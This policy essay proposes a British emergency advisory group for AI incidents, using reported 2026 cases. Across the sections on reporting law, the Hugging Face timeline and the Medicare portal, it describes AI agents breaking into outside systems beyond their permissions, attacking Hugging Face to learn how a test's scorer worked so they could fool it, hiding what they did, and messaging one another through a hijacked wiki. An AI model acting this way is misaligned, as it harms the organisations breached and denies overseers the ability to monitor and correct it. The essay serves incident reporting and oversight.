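The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

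That phrase is open to interpretation. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the European Commission would not disclose the filing date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the company reported promptly.

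California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days. An official from that office testified on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had anticipated this problem in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of these incidents, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer and that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

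Arnold and Llerena noted in July that nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. On 26 August, sixteen days after the official's testimony, investigators reported that they had. The risk requirement might still have excluded the incident, but the law made reporting depend on facts that a report would have helped to establish.

The federal AI institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could supply testers in an emergency. Its independence is less certain, because its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The government's unpublished testing framework might also cover emergencies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) says that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked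 the White House to publish it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to TIME, the think tank wanted officials to be able to restrict public access to a model and compel companies to share information in an emergency. Restricting access could do great damage if ministers misdiagnosed the problem, since hospitals and banks may rely on the model.

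In February 2026, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed a crisis strategy for a different danger, AI spreading false information during an event such as a terrorist attack. Think Digital Partners (2026) reports that they wanted chatbots to show prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events, and AI companies to set up new channels for sharing intelligence about threats.

After the July incident, Arnold and Llerena suggested that developers send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem. They also wanted reporting to cover unreleased models and to begin before anyone suffers serious harm. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. It proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause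 investigations*.

Most of these proposals would help governments obtain information or act on it, but they offer less guidance on who should interpret it in the first few days. In a statement carried by Euronext in August, OpenAI promised to convene AI institutes, independent evaluators and rival companies. Its experience would be valuable at such a meeting, but it should not choose the advisers for a future emergency, because its agents caused the latest one.

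### The Hugging Face incident

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The agents' activity that later led to the break-in begins during OpenAI's internal work |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
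| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

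Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, but the sources may have meant the first conversation about the cause. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

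OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before the public learned of it, officials said (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*). In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee was still asking on 4 September what assessment the government had made and which reporting rules applied (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

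OpenAI chose the outside experts. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings about the intrusion, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report could not independently check the events since May.

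Even so, the explanation changed. OpenAI first said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. A minister who had relied on the first account would have correctly blamed the agents but been wrong about the purpose of the attack for five weeks.

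### The Medicare portal

An advisory group can't advise on an incident that nobody has reported. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and texts the government released to parliament.

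OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching its past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia through an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The delay was about 92 days: 54 before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 before it emailed the agency, and nine inside the Australian government. The Prime Minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal saw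 patients' records.

### An illustrative group

This illustrative design is for a British government that wants advice on an AI system acting outside its permitted limits. Its numbers are judgements. It uses SAGE's existing rules, so the government could convene the group without new legislation.

#### Trigger

A duty officer in the Cabinet Office receives reports at any hour and checks three conditions:

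- An AI system has entered or damaged another organisation's systems without permission.
- Nobody can confirm who controls the system, or that it has stopped.
- The same system, or one like it, may be doing the same thing elsewhere.

If a report meets one condition, the officer tells the Government Chief Scientific Adviser within two hours. If it meets two, the adviser calls a precautionary meeting within twelve hours. None of the conditions requires proof of injury or a large financial loss. To avoid exhausting the members with false alarms, the chairs and two specialists can end the process after a half-hour call, but they must record why.

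#### Chair and core members

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs the group, as is usual for SAGE. An accident investigator from an industry such as aviation co-chairs it, because early explanations of accidents are often wrong and investigators are used to testing them.

| Role | People | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser, as chair | 1 | What does the minister have to decide, and by when? |
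| Accident investigator, as co-chair | 1 | Which other explanations fit the evidence? |
| Researchers on AI agents | 2 | What was the system trying to do, and could it try again? |
| Tester from AISI | 1 | Do other models behave in the same way? |
| Computer security specialists | 3 | Has the attack stopped, and who else is at risk? |
| Safety engineer | 1 | Which safeguards failed together? |
| Specialist in the affected service | 1 | What happens to users if the service closes? |
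| Psychologist | 1 | How will staff and the public respond to a warning? |
| Economist | 1 | Which costs have the options left out? |
| Lawyer | 1 | Which powers does the government have? |

That makes thirteen people. One of the security specialists should come from the National Cyber Security Centre, which supports the response to major cyber incidents. AISI supplies a member but not the chair, because it could be the source of an emergency. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). If the emergency began in a test AISI ran, its member becomes a witness and a university researcher takes the seat.

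Up to eight observers represent the departments involved and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. Staff from the developer and the company it harmed appear as witnesses and leave before the discussion. They answer written questions within six hours, and the group records any refusal. The group interviews the two companies separately, so that neither can adjust its account to match the other's.

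#### Reserves

The secretariat keeps a register with three reserves for each seat, or 39 people. No more than two of them work for the same employer. Reserves replace members who have a conflict of interest, and they relieve tired members after 72 hours. At least five people among the members and reserves hold high-level security clearance, so that the group can form a separate, unpublished sub-group for secret evidence, as SAGE's rules allow.

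Members and reserves practise together twice a year and update their declarations of interest each time, because interests can change quickly. In her September letter, the science committee's chair objected that the head of a public research funding agency had accepted a senior job at Anthropic while keeping his public post.

### What the group delivers

The deadlines run from the first report that meets two conditions, even if the group meets later.

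| Deadline | Form | Recipients | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | One page: what the group knows, what it doesn't know, and precautions that are easy to reverse | The responsible minister, COBR and the National Cyber Security Centre | Urgent warnings the same day; the full page within seven days |
| 72 hours | Up to five pages: competing explanations with probabilities, options with likely effects, and any dissent | The same people, the devolved governments and foreign AI institutes | Within seven days, with dangerous details in a restricted annex |
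| Two weeks | Up to twenty pages: the likely cause, similar risks elsewhere, and questions for a full investigation | Ministers and the Commons science committee | When ministers decide, and within 28 days at most |

The papers include confidence levels, and any redactions follow the disclosure schedule. The group then disbands or tells ministers why it should continue. A full investigation may take months and needs different people, so the group's last task is to recommend who should run it.

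### Running the July incident through the design

Suppose the duty officer reads Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. An AI agent has broken into a company, and nobody knows who controls it, so the first two conditions apply. The group's papers are due on 17, 19 and 30 July. The first might read:

> An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which reports that it has contained the attack (medium confidence). We do not know who ran the agent. It could belong to criminals, a foreign state or an AI developer. British organisations that use Hugging Face should check their accounts today. We have asked the leading developers to search the records of their internal tests and will report their answers, or refusals, by 19 July.

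In the first week, the group might have helped most by putting its question to developers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after OpenAI's announcement that his company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI's staff knew about the attack by 17 July but asked only whether it had affected their data. A group that interviewed Delangue could have passed on his suspicion that day. At best, OpenAI would have identified its agents about three days sooner.

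The larger benefit would have come after 20 July, when the group could have asked every organisation running similar tests to pause them and check its safeguards. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and AISI's incident came to light at about the same time. A pause in the previous week might have prevented AISI's incident, but only if the checks had found the weakness. It could not have undone break-ins that had already happened.

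The group would also have given outsiders a list of unanswered questions. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July AI executives were demanding details and neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's August report still omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. If the group had asked for those instructions and recorded OpenAI's refusal, outsiders would have known a month earlier that they were missing.

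But the group could not have prevented the attack, which ended three days before the announcement. Its two-week report would probably have repeated OpenAI's mistaken account of the motive, because METR and Redwood needed access to about 1,300 records of the agents' work to correct it. Three investigators did their on-site work in six days, so a preliminary correction by 30 July was possible in principle if OpenAI had opened its records at once. A British group had no power to make it do so, and even the EU's new powers did not begin until 2 August.

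The design would have helped even less with the Medicare breach. The Australian government could not have convened such a group before 10 September, when OpenAI's email arrived, and by then the breach was almost three months old. Two reporting rules would have helped more. Developers should notify a single government contact within 24 hours of discovering an unauthorised entry, and agencies should pass on any report they receive within another 24 hours. Together, these rules would have cut the 92-day delay to about 56 days. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would require better monitoring inside the company.

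By September the group could not have contained anything, but a one-day meeting would still have been worthwhile. The most useful question for the group to ask would have been whether OpenAI's agents had entered other government systems, since it eventually emerged that they had accessed four agencies.

### Two ways the group could fail

The group could end up repeating the developer's version of events. The developer holds the records and its engineers understand them, so tired advisers with a deadline may accept their clear explanation when nobody else can give one. A warning sign would be a 72-hour paper in which every statement about the cause comes from the developer. The co-chair should check for this before the paper goes out, label any such statement "company account only", and ask for outside investigators to see the underlying records.

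Officials could also stop convening the group. A meeting of emergency advisers is newsworthy, and a minister who is courting investment from an AI company may prefer a private phone call. If this were happening, a growing number of reports would meet two conditions without leading to a meeting. Every three months, the secretariat should publish how many reports met two conditions and how many of those led to a meeting. The science committee should question the Government Chief Scientific Adviser whenever the two numbers differ.
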